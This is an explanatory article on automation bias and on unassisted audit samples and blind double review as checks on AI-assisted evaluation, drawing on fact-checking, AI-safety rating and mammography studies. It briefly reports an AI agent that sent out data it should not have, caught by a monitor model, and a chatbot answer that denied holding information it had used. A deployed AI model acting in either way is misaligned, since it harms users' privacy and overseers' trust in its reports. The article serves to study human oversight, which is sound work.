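# Unassisted audit samples and blind double review as checks on AI-assisted evaluation

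## What AI-assisted evaluation is and why it needs checking

In AI-assisted evaluation, a person judges a piece of work, such as a chatbot's answer, an exam script or an X-ray image, while seeing an AI system's opinion of it. The AI supplies a verdict, reasons or evidence, which the person can use or ignore, and the person makes the final decision. The hope is that the two together will catch more than either would alone. But a person who relies on the assistant tends to overlook what it overlooks, and the ordinary record of the evaluation doesn't show whether this has happened. Unassisted audit samples and blind double review are two ways to check.

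Fact-checking of AI-written text is a typical case. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini model. Paid participants recruited through the website Prolific judged whether individual sentences were accurate, and could search the web to do so. In the assisted versions, an AI fact-checker had already checked the sentence. It had split the sentence into separate claims, searched for evidence, selected quotations, written out its reasoning about each claim and rated the whole sentence. Some raters saw all of this with a confidence figure, while others saw only part of it. The instructions warned them that the rating could be wrong.

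Suppose a sentence gives the wrong year for a treaty, and the assistant has found a web page with the same mistake. It rates the sentence accurate and quotes the page. The rater finds the quotation convincing and also marks the sentence accurate, but might have found a better source when working alone.

### A thousand items

The terms needed to describe what went wrong there are easiest to define with a numerical example. An *item* is one thing to judge, here a sentence. A *fault* is whatever the review is meant to find in an item, here a factual error. An item without a fault is *sound*. In this example, a reviewer judges 1,000 items, 50 of which contain a fault.

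| | Item has a fault | Item is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reports a fault | 40 | 38 (false alarms) | 78 |
| Reviewer passes the item | 10 (misses) | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all items that contain a fault (50 of 1,000, or 5%). A *miss* is a fault the reviewer does not report, and a *false alarm* is a report of a fault where there is none. *Sensitivity* is the share of faulty items in which the reviewer reports the fault (40 of 50, or 80%). *Specificity* is the share of sound items that the reviewer passes (912 of 950, or 96%).

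These two rates should be kept separate because, when faults are rare, a single accuracy figure hides how well a reviewer finds them. The reviewer in the table is right about 952 items, or 95.2%, but someone who passed all 1,000 without reading them would be right about 950. The reviewer's fault reports also need checking, because 38 of the 78 are false alarms. Even a specificity of 96% produces this many false alarms when so many of the items are sound.

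All of this requires a *reference standard*, the best available finding of the truth about an item, against which reviews are scored. Jain and colleagues used labels from high-quality human raters. Medicine often has a firmer standard, such as a biopsy. In other fields, people may disagree about what the truth is. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring system whose maker counts a shortlist as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75% and the shortlist fails. The person overseeing the system may still judge the shortlist fair, and European discrimination law need not follow the maker's formula. Until someone decides which finding is the reference standard, nobody can say whether passing that shortlist was a miss.

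### Automation bias

The rater who passed the wrong treaty date gave a machine's suggestion too much weight. Psychologists call this tendency *automation bias* and were studying it in cockpits long before chatbots existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as relying too much on automated output while discounting contradictory information. The report adds that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

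Automation bias comes in two forms. In an *omission error*, as Skitka defines it in *Automation*, a report for NASA, people fail to notice a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. In a *commission error*, they follow the aid's directive or warning without checking it against other information, or despite contrary information. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives a cockpit example of each. In the omission error, a plane on autopilot drifts from its altitude, no alert sounds, and the pilot doesn't correct the drift although the altimeter shows it. In the commission error, one engine is on fire, and the crew follows an automated checklist's instruction to shut down a different one, against the evidence of their instruments. Most of the pilots in an early simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues made this error.

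A reviewer makes an omission error by overlooking a problem the assistant did not flag, which produces a miss, and a commission error by accepting a wrong flag, which produces a false alarm. The distinction is slightly less clear when the assistant marks a false sentence "accurate", because it is recommending a pass rather than staying silent, but a reviewer who accepts that label still misses the error.

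Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence that the machine was wrong. A pilot who follows a machine's bad instruction when no instrument contradicts it has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also separate a weak form, in which the person never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person looks at it and defers to the machine anyway. Telling people to check the evidence might help with the weak form but do little for the strong one.

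People can also rely on a system too little. Some reject its advice after seeing it fail, even when it does better than they do. This is called *algorithm aversion*. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice.

Over-reliance is hard to detect because it can accompany a real improvement. In Skitka's flight simulation, students with a monitoring aid did better overall than students without one, but missed far more of the events that the aid failed to announce. Jain and colleagues found something similar on sentences about which their assistant was unsure. Raters who saw its verdict and reasoning did better than unaided raters when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong. But raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence did no worse than unaided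 raters on the sentences that the assistant had misjudged. Similarly, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a model's two candidate answers helped people when the model was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. Whether an assistant causes misses therefore has to be measured for that assistant, with the reviewers and kind of item involved.

### Why the log looks the same either way

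The reviewing software logs the assistant's verdict and the reviewer's verdict for each item. Where the two differ, a supervisor can go back and see who was right. But if both pass a faulty item, its entry reads "pass, pass", just like the entries for hundreds of sound items, so the supervisor can't identify it from the log.

How often a reviewer agrees with the assistant does not show whether the reviewer is checking its work. A reviewer who accepts every answer without checking agrees 100% of the time, and so does a careful reviewer whose assistant makes no mistakes. Even a reasonable number of disagreements does not show that the reviewer is paying attention.

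To see why, suppose the assistant performs as shown in the table above. It flags 78 items, 40 of them correctly, and passes 922, 10 of which have faults. Two reviewers, A and B, each review the same 1,000 items with this assistant, and each overrules it 30 times.

| Assistant's verdict, then reviewer's | Items in the log (the same for A and B) | Faulty items among them, reviewer A | Faulty items among them, reviewer B |
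|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, report | 53 | 40 | 15 |
| Flag, pass | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Pass, report | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Pass, pass | 917 | 5 | 10 |

Both reviewers agree with the assistant on 970 items, or 97%. Both drop 25 of its flags and add 5 reports. Reviewer A drops only false alarms and adds only real faults, and ends with a sensitivity of 90%. Reviewer B drops only correct flags and adds only false alarms, and ends with a sensitivity of 30%. The example is extreme, but the two logs have identical counts. The reviewers differ only in the last two columns, which come from a reference standard that the log does not contain.

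Raees and Papangelis reach the same conclusion from the research literature. Agreement with an AI does not show whether people were right to agree, or how the advice influenced them. If a system is mostly correct, people who simply comply with it will score well.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine time stamps for signs of inattention. A reviewer who approves long documents in two seconds each is plainly not reading them. A longer review time is weaker evidence of independent judgment, since a reviewer can spend five minutes on an item and still be swayed by the assistant. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that a single decision will rarely be enough to prove automation bias, which is a practical difficulty for the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 of the Act explicitly mentions the bias and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them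 to remain aware of it.

Even if a customer complains about the treaty date and the miss becomes known, no one can tell whether the same rater would have caught the error without the assistant, because unaided raters also miss many wrong dates. If the rater would have caught it, the miss is *assistant-induced*. Finding out requires some reviews done without the assistant.

### Two designs that bring misses to light

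An *unassisted audit sample* is a randomly chosen share of the items under review, which people judge without AI help. Before reviewing begins, the software selects, say, one item in ten and hides the assistant's output on it. Because the selection is random, these items should contain about the same proportion of faults as the rest, at about the same difficulty. The results give a *baseline*, which is the measured performance of unassisted reviewers on the same kind of items in the same period. If reviewers correctly report faults in 4.5% of the unassisted items but only 4% of the assisted ones, and prevalence is 5% in both, then assistance is making them miss about an additional one in ten of all faults. Because the comparison is between averages, it can show that the assistant causes more misses than it prevents, but not which assisted items contain those misses.

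In *blind double review*, two reviewers judge the same item, and neither sees the other's verdict before giving their own. If only one reports a fault, one of them is wrong, and the disagreement marks the item for another look. *Arbitration* is the step in which a third reviewer or a group settles the disagreement. Faults that both reviewers miss go undetected, and how many there are depends on whether the reviewers have *independent errors*, meaning that one reviewer missing a fault makes the other neither more nor less likely to miss it. If each reviewer misses 10 of the 50 faults, both will miss about 2 of the same faults if their errors are independent, and all 10 if they always miss the same ones. Seeing the same assistant's output gives two reviewers an obvious reason to miss the same faults, even if they never see each other's verdicts.

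Related ideas appear in general advice on human oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends making people form a judgement before they see the AI's recommendation, and auditing a sample of the cases in which they agreed with it. This audit differs from an unassisted audit sample because it checks finished verdicts for rubber-stamping, whereas the items in an unassisted sample are set aside before anyone has judged them.

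### How breast screening works

Breast cancer screening has long relied on double reading, and screening programmes follow women for years afterwards, so they eventually discover many of the cancers that readers missed. This makes their records unusually useful for studying review. The item under review is one woman's set of mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts), and the fault is a cancer.

England invites women for breast screening every three years from the age of 50 up to their 71st birthday. Two readers examine the images, and each decides whether to *recall* the woman for further tests or return her to routine screening. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) explains that some services leave the decision to a third reader and others convene a panel. It adds that arbitration can raise specificity but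 not sensitivity. A cancer that neither reader notices causes no disagreement, so it isn't sent to arbitration.

Women whom the readers recall go on to a second stage called assessment, which, according to *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment*, consists of more imaging, a clinical examination and, where needed, a needle biopsy. The results provide the reference standard for these women, most of whom turn out not to have cancer. Women who are not recalled have no such tests, so their outcomes become known only later. Some are diagnosed with cancer before their next appointment, and these cancers are called *interval cancers*. Others have a cancer that is found at the next screening round.

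Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, show these stages in the screening of 401,682 English women, each assessed by two readers who did not see each other's decisions. Among the 315,395 women who had been screened before, the first reader wanted to recall 3.9% and the second 3.6%, and 3.0% were recalled after arbitration. The readers agreed on 97.2% of these women. Yet of the 5,577 in whom doctors found a cancer at that screen, at the next one or between the two, both readers had decided against recalling 2,464. Many of those cancers were probably invisible or not yet there when the readers looked, so it would be wrong to call all 2,464 misses. The agreement rate does not reveal these cases because it counts them as agreements.

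Breast screening programmes carry out double reading in different ways. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* reports that in the Netherlands, the second reader may settle a disagreement by looking at the case again with the first reader's decision in view. The two readers may also discuss the case or send it to a third. Of the five British services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, only one kept its readers blind to each other's decisions. Two of the five sent every proposed recall to arbitration, and the other three sent only disagreements.

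Interval cancers also show how much a sensitivity figure depends on what counts as a fault. *Breast screening*, the English guidance on monitoring them, reports about 9 cancers found by screening and 3 interval cancers for every 1,000 women screened. If all twelve count as faults, sensitivity is 75%. But when reviewers re-examine the earlier mammograms, they find no visible cancer in about 80% of the interval cases. In another 13% the signs were so slight that most readers would not have detected them, and in the remaining 7% most readers would have. Sensitivity rises to about 94% if the only interval cancers counted are those with some visible sign, and to about 98% if only those that most readers would have detected are counted.

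## Misses caused by the assistant, and how to tell them from other errors

Years of follow-up can show that a reader missed a cancer, but not whether an assistant caused the miss. Calling a miss assistant-induced is a *counterfactual* claim that the same reviewer, looking at the same item at the same moment, would have caught the problem without the assistant.

*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) turns this idea into a table that pairs a person's AI-assisted decision with the decision they would have made alone. An item with a fault has four possible outcomes.

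| | Would report the fault unaided | Would miss the fault unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Reports it with the assistant | Caught either way | Rescue |
| Misses it with the assistant | Assistant-induced miss | Missed either way |

A rescue is a fault that the reviewer finds only because of the assistant. When an item has no fault, the assistant can also cause a false alarm or prevent one.

### Gross harm and net effect

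An assistant's *gross harm* is the number of misses it induces. Its *net effect* is the number of rescues minus the number of induced misses. Suppose the reviewer catches 40 of the 50 faulty items from the earlier example unaided, and 42 with an assistant. The net effect is two more faults caught, but assistants with very different numbers of rescues and induced misses could produce it.

| Outcome | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
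|---|---|---|
| Caught either way | 40 | 32 |
| Rescue | 2 | 10 |
| Assistant-induced miss | 0 | 8 |
| Missed either way | 8 | 0 |

Assistant X causes no misses. Assistant Y makes the reviewer miss 8 faults they would have caught alone, but helps them catch 10 they would have missed. If a reviewer catches U of N faults unaided and S of the same N with the assistant, the number of misses caused by the assistant is at least U − S (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of U and N − S. In this example the range is 0 to 8, and the totals alone can't narrow it.

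X and Y catch the same number of faults, but a workflow that kept the reviewer's own catches and added Y's rescues would find all 50. If the 8 faults that the reviewer loses share some feature that the AI can't recognise, assisted reviewers will probably keep missing faults of that kind. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) therefore sets separate targets for the correct human answers that an AI may cause people to lose and the correct answers that it should help them recover. In its crowdsourcing experiment, a stricter recovery target led people to recover more correct answers.

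Researchers can't directly observe whether the assistant caused a particular miss, because a reviewer can't judge the same item for the first time both with and without it. They approximate the comparison by giving the same items to different people, some with the assistant and some without, or to the same people once each way. They can also ask a reviewer for a judgement, show them the AI's answer and see whether they change their mind.

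AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues secretly shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category. When six breast radiologists rated an image first and then saw the altered rating, they abandoned a correct rating for the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases, or 34%. This is about as close as an experiment can get to observing an assistant cause an error. However, a wrong category does not necessarily mean a missed cancer. People who have already made a judgment may also respond to advice differently from people who see it at the start.

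When the radiologists saw the altered rating first, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases, though they might have got some of those wrong anyway. Heatmaps showing the image areas behind the AI's rating roughly halved both figures, but the heatmap sessions came last, so practice could have helped. Half the cases were malignant and the AI's error rate was far above that of a clinical system, so these rates don't apply to routine screening.

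### Splitting the effect by whether the AI was right

Averages can reveal part of the gross harm if the evaluator separates the items that the AI judges correctly from those it gets wrong. Good advice should raise accuracy on the first group, and bad advice may lower it on the second. As long as people judge the same items with and without the assistant, the overall change is a weighted sum:

change in accuracy = P(AI right) × (change where the AI is right) + P(AI wrong) × (change where the AI is wrong)

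P(AI right) is the share of items the AI gets right. Each change is the accuracy of assisted people minus that of unaided people, in percentage points.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected the numbers needed for this calculation on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The 416 raters, recruited through Prolific, judged such things as whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and which proposed answers to a question about a culture were true. For each item, three people answered unaided and three answered with each of two kinds of assistance. The most common answer in each group of three counted as that group's answer.

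In *Top-N assistance*, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. The software shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence so that raters could not simply pick the one with the highest confidence. In *iterative subtask delegation*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash broke the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

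| | Top-N (Sonnet) | Subtask delegation (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Items the model gets right on its own | 65.3% | 63.4% |
| Change in human accuracy where the model is right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Human accuracy where the model is wrong, unaided and assisted | 36.7%, 20.6% | 36.2%, 21.8% |
| Change where the model is wrong | −16.1 points | −14.4 points |

For Top-N, the gain contributes 0.653 × 7.3 = 4.8 points and the loss 0.347 × 16.1 = 5.6 points. The net effect of about −0.8 points matches the observed fall in overall accuracy from 62.5% to 61.7%. For subtask delegation, the gain contributes 0.634 × 11.5 = 7.3 points and the loss 0.366 × 14.4 = 5.3 points. The net gain of 2.0 points matches the observed rise from 62.5% to 64.5%.

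Overall accuracy changed little with Top-N and rose slightly with delegation, because gains on items that Sonnet got right offset losses on items that it got wrong. With Top-N, the groups lost about 220 correct answers on the items Sonnet got wrong and gained about 190 on the items it got right. With delegation, they lost about 210 and gained about 290. If the conditions were otherwise alike, the gross harm was at least as large as these losses, because some groups may have improved on items that Sonnet got wrong, which would have offset further losses.

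The formula also gives the accuracy at which an assistant breaks even. If the gain and the loss stayed the same, Top-N would help overall once the model was right on more than about 69% of items (the loss, 16.1, divided by the sum of the two, 23.4). For delegation the threshold is about 56%. The gain and the loss would probably change, though, since people may rely more heavily on an assistant that is seldom wrong.

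These figures count errors of every kind. The most useful results on misses come from the robot dataset, SafeAgentBench. On unsafe detailed plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% unaided to 81.2% with Top-N and 84.9% with delegation, so the share of these plans that were missed rose from about 10% to 19% and 15%, respectively. Accuracy on safe plans increased.

The alternatives in the Top-N list did little to protect people from the assistant's errors. On the deception dataset, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of the answers people chose from the list were correct. Delegation often left people little to do. On the culture questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

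One item from the deception dataset shows what such a miss can look like. A user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders matched the user's "demographic trend", and it chose "statistically less likely", which presumes the user is male. When the user then asked about their gender, the chatbot replied that it had no information about it. The reference label is "deceptive", and all three unaided raters agreed. With Top-N, two of three raters judged the reply not deceptive, even though the correct reading was on their list.

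### Other explanations for a miss

People also make more mistakes on the items that an AI gets wrong simply because many of those items are hard. In Shi and colleagues' data, unaided raters were right on about 76% of the items that Sonnet got right, but on only 36.7% of the items that it got wrong. Assisted raters were right on only 20.6% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, and only this further drop might be due to the assistant. An evaluator who had only the assisted figures could easily blame the assistant for all of the errors on those items.

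Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. If reviewers do their unassisted work in the morning and their assisted work late in the day, misses caused by tiredness will be wrongly attributed to the assistant. Tired reviewers should do worse whether the AI is right or wrong, whereas reviewers who rely on the AI do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong.

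The two causes can combine, since a tired reviewer may check the assistant's work less carefully. To account for this, the counterfactual comparison is with the same reviewer, equally tired but working alone.

Readers also change their verdicts by chance. Suppose a reader has a 70% chance of spotting a certain subtle cancer on each independent reading. If they read it twice without the assistant, there is a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that they will catch it the first time and miss it the second. If the second reading had been assisted, this would look like a miss caused by the assistant. The reverse is equally likely, so the average detection rate doesn't change. Counting individual changes of verdict therefore exaggerates gross harm unless another group reads the items twice unaided to show how often verdicts change by chance.

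Some raters may also be better at the task than others. Shi and colleagues warn that their results are observational and do not establish that the assistance caused the differences. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that participants were randomly assigned to them. On SafeAgentBench, 11 people supplied all the unaided ratings, compared with 43 for subtask delegation, so the skill of a few individuals could account for some of the difference there.

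A weaker group of raters would probably do worse both on items the assistant got right and on items it got wrong. In an analysis of individual raters that gave each dataset equal weight, people with Top-N gained 10.7 points where Sonnet was right and lost 12.6 where it was wrong. People with delegation gained 17.5 points where Gemini was right and lost 10.8 where it was wrong. These opposite changes are good evidence that assistance moved raters toward the assistant's answers, although the exact size of the effect is less certain.

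The split is also imperfect because Shi and colleagues sorted the items by the answers the models gave when working alone, which could differ from the advice that raters saw. On the factual and cultural questions, the models working alone could search the web, but the assistants couldn't. This may help explain why Top-N lowered accuracy by 26 points on the factual questions. An item that counts as "AI right" can still contain an error the assistant caused. For example, Gemini's own answer to a question about a Danish film director was correct, but the steps it filled in led three raters to three different wrong names. One of the three unaided raters had found the right name.

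Bookkeeping mistakes can also look like an effect of the assistant. Shi and colleagues at first included older ratings in the unaided group for the factual questions, which gave it about seven answers per question, while the assisted groups had three. A majority vote of seven is more reliable than a majority vote of three, and the extra votes reversed the apparent effect of assistance. On the culture questions, their software silently discarded 26% of the unaided answers because of formatting but almost none of the answers given with delegation, which accounted for most of delegation's apparent advantage there. They corrected both problems before the final analysis.

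A wrong reference standard can also make raters appear to rely too much on the assistant. Raters seemed to have done so when the model judged one transcript of an AI agent at work "suspicious". When the researchers read the transcript, they found that the agent had sent out data it should not have, so the model's verdict was right.

### What happens when an AI misses a cancer

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the best-known experiments on how radiologists respond when an AI misjudges a mammogram. In it, 27 radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI while rating 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when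 it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

The experiment had no unaided readings, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The 60-point gap among inexperienced readers therefore combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice, and perhaps a difference in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms. If these readers would have correctly rated half of each set on their own, each kind of advice changed their accuracy by about 30 points. If they would have correctly rated only 20% of the 12 mammograms with wrong advice, that advice did almost no net harm. The accuracy figures can't rule out this second case, though it is hard to believe.

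Inexperienced readers followed suggestions that were too high more readily than experienced readers did, which is further evidence that the suggestions had an influence. The study therefore supports the conclusion that radiologists at every level can be swayed, but it can't show how many of their errors the assistant caused. Sánchez writes that accuracy "fell" when the suggestion was wrong, which sounds like a before-and-after comparison, but the study compared one set of mammograms with another.

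*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) provided the missing comparison. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included many cases on which the AI failed.

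| What the AI did | Number of cases | Median result unaided | Median result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 14 | 71% sensitivity | 39% sensitivity |
| Raised a false alarm | 14 | 21% specificity | 39% specificity |

The other 32 cases were 26 cancers that the AI marked and 6 normal cases that it left unmarked. The median reader went from finding 10 of the 14 cancers that the AI missed to finding between 5 and 6. The difficulty of the cases can't explain this drop, because the cases were the same both times. Ordinary inconsistency can't explain it either, because it would have produced about as many new catches as new misses. Readers' eyes also paused slightly less often on these cancers, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' view that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight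 the right area.

The result for false alarms is more puzzling, because readers were less likely to recall the women in these 14 normal cases when they could see the AI's incorrect marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly flagged unaided. Only two flagged it with the AI, although the AI displayed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured readers, in which case the AI's false alarms helped them reach the right verdict.

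The fixed order of the rounds suggests another explanation, since every reader worked unaided first. If readers had become generally more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, they would have caught fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms, as they did. Remembering the cases would probably have improved their sensitivity instead. Giving half of the readers the AI in the first round would have helped to separate its effect from the effect of going second. The 26 cancers that the AI marked provide a partial check, because general reluctance would lower sensitivity on those too, although the marks would raise it.

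The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in real screening. The 32-point fall in sensitivity applies only to cancers that the AI misses, so its effect on overall sensitivity depends on how many the AI misses. If an AI misses one cancer in ten, a 32-point fall on those lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, which a gain of about 3.6 points on the other nine-tenths would cancel out.

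But the fall itself might also differ in practice. Readers may trust an AI less if they see it fail often, and they may behave differently when a test contains so many cancers. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, another study with an unusually high share of cancers, unaided readers found many more cancers and raised many more false alarms than the original screening had. With AI support, their sensitivity fell by 7% and their specificity rose by 28%, the same directions as in Taib and colleagues' results.

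Older research supports the finding about misses more clearly than the one about false alarms. *The message matters* summarises experiments with earlier detection software in which people missed more cancers when the software failed to mark them than when they had no software. In the same line of research, wrong marks usually led to more false alarms.

Experience may explain part of the difference. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. Taib and colleagues' readers were also experienced, and may have found it easier to dismiss a wrong mark than to notice a missing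 one. But they had little experience working with AI, and the researchers consider the study a pilot.

AI support can still improve reading overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, both with and without AI support. Detection accuracy rose with AI from 0.93 to 0.97, measured by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random normal one. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but either change could be due to chance.

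The eye tracking suggests how the same assistant could both help and harm. With the AI, radiologists looked directly at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 on the area containing the lesion. Concentrating on marked areas saves effort when the marks are in the right place, but it makes the reader less likely to look at a cancer that lies elsewhere. Gommers and colleagues raised the possibility of automation bias, as AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports.

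Their averages don't conflict with Taib and colleagues' result, because the averages cover all the cancers in the set, not only those the AI missed. Across 900 readings of cancer cases, the radiologists caught 735 cancers unaided and 785 with the AI, a net gain of 50. They missed 115 with the AI. From these totals alone, the number of cancers a reader caught unaided but missed with the AI could be anything from 0 to 115.

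## Unassisted audit samples: what they measure and how to run them

In the experiment by Gommers and colleagues, radiologists read every mammogram both with and without AI. In normal work, reviewers produce only one of the two readings, so an organisation that wants to know how an assistant affects its own reviewers has to arrange some unassisted reviews, which it can do in three ways.

In a *split sample*, the basic unassisted audit sample, a random share of items gets only an unaided review. With an *added reviewer*, every item gets its usual assisted review, and a second person also judges a random share of the items unaided. In a *repeat reading*, the same person judges an item once with assistance and once without, some weeks apart.

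| Design | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Split sample | Difference in average results between assisted and unaided reviews | Doesn't show which assisted verdicts were wrong |
| Added reviewer | The same difference, plus the particular items on which the two disagree | The two reviewers may differ in skill |
| Repeat reading | Difference within the same person on the same item | Memory, the order of the readings and chance |

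A split sample takes the least work because it needs no additional reviews, and the evaluator can compare confirmed faults per 1,000 items without having to find the faults nobody reported.

Adding a reviewer costs more but also finds specific misses. Suppose 200 faulty items get both reviews. The assisted reviewers report 160 of the faults, the unaided reviewers report 150, and both groups report 130 of the same faults. The assisted reviewers found 10 more faults overall but missed 20 that the unaided reviewers found, which the organisation can now correct. Those misses can't all be attributed to the assistant, because two unaided reviewers would also disagree about some items. The software should also assign reviewers at random, because even the overall difference will mislead if the best people always do the second reviews.

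A repeat reading, the design Taib and colleagues used, comes closest to answering the counterfactual question because it removes differences between people. It suits occasional tests better than daily work, since the second verdict comes weeks after it is needed. Reviewers should read half the items with assistance first, to avoid the fixed order that made that study's results harder to interpret.

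### Running the audit

The software should select audit items at random after they arrive and before anyone has seen them or the assistant's verdict on them. If a supervisor chooses the items, or if reviewers can decline unassisted ones, one group may end up with more of the difficult ones. Selecting whole days is riskier than selecting individual items, because the staff and the mix of items can differ from day to day.

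Reviewers shouldn't see the assistant's verdict or anything that could reveal it, such as a highlighted sentence, a partly completed form or an item's place at the top of an urgent queue. The assistant should still process the audit items in the background, and the software should store its verdicts out of reviewers' sight for use in the analysis.

Reviewers may take more care over an item if they know it is part of an audit. In a split sample, they will notice that the assistant's output is missing, but they needn't know what the results are for. The audit is easier to conceal when a second reviewer judges the same item without the assistant, because neither reviewer needs to know about the other.

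An experiment by Jain and colleagues suggests why effort matters. They offered some unaided raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. On sentences where the AI was unsure and wrong, these raters were right 67.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% for raters without a bonus. The difference was barely statistically significant, and overall accuracy didn't rise significantly. But if an audit makes people try harder in the same way, it will raise the baseline on the items where the assistant fails and make the assistant look more harmful than it is.

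Someone then has to decide which verdicts were right. Jain and colleagues used the majority verdict of three raters trained in fact-checking as their reference standard. Whoever decides shouldn't see the assistant's output, or its mistakes may enter the reference standard and go uncounted. They also shouldn't know which verdicts were assisted, and should examine assisted and unassisted items equally closely. If they search the unassisted items harder, they will find more faults there, and the unassisted reviewers will appear to have missed more.

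The results should show misses separately for items the assistant flagged and items it passed. Suppose each group in a split sample contains 500 faulty items, of which the assistant flags 400 and passes 100.

| | Faults the assistant flagged (400) | Faults the assistant passed (100) | All faults (500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by assisted reviewers | 20 (5%) | 55 (55%) | 75 (15%) |
| Missed by unaided reviewers | 60 (15%) | 40 (40%) | 100 (20%) |

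Overall, the assistant reduces misses from 20% to 15%. But among the faults the assistant missed, assisted reviewers miss 55% and unaided reviewers miss only 40%. An evaluator who reported only the last column would recommend the assistant without noticing that reviewers had become worse at catching its mistakes. Measuring such differences reliably can take many audit items when faults are rare.

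### Why the baseline must be concurrent

Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments show that measuring unaided reviewers only once, before introducing the assistant, and using that figure from then on can be seriously misleading.

In the first of three main waves of experiments, 475 unaided people rated the full set of 1,918 sentences, and 75.1% of their ratings were correct. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences. It had checked each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable checks that gave the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better.

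The second wave tested whether assistance could help people with these uncertain sentences. Jain and colleagues split their raters into ten groups and ran the ten conditions side by side. One group worked unaided, and each of the other nine got a different form of assistance, such as a pair of opposing arguments. They measured a new unaided group instead of reusing the first wave's figures because raters might have improved with practice, and results might vary with the time of day or week.

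Unaided raters were right about 67.3% of the 280 sentences. Raters who saw only search results and selected quotations were right about 73.3%, and none of the other eight kinds of assistance improved accuracy significantly. When the AI was right, this evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Unlike the AI's reasoning and verdicts, it did not harm accuracy when the AI was wrong.

By the third wave, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set but was 74.1% on the 280 uncertain sentences. Showing raters only the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and raters who saw everything, including the verdict and the confidence figure, scored only 70.0%.

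If Jain and colleagues had kept the second wave's baseline of 67.3%, they would have concluded that full assistance raised accuracy by 2.7 points. But compared with unaided raters in the same wave as the assisted raters, full assistance lowered accuracy by 4.1 points.

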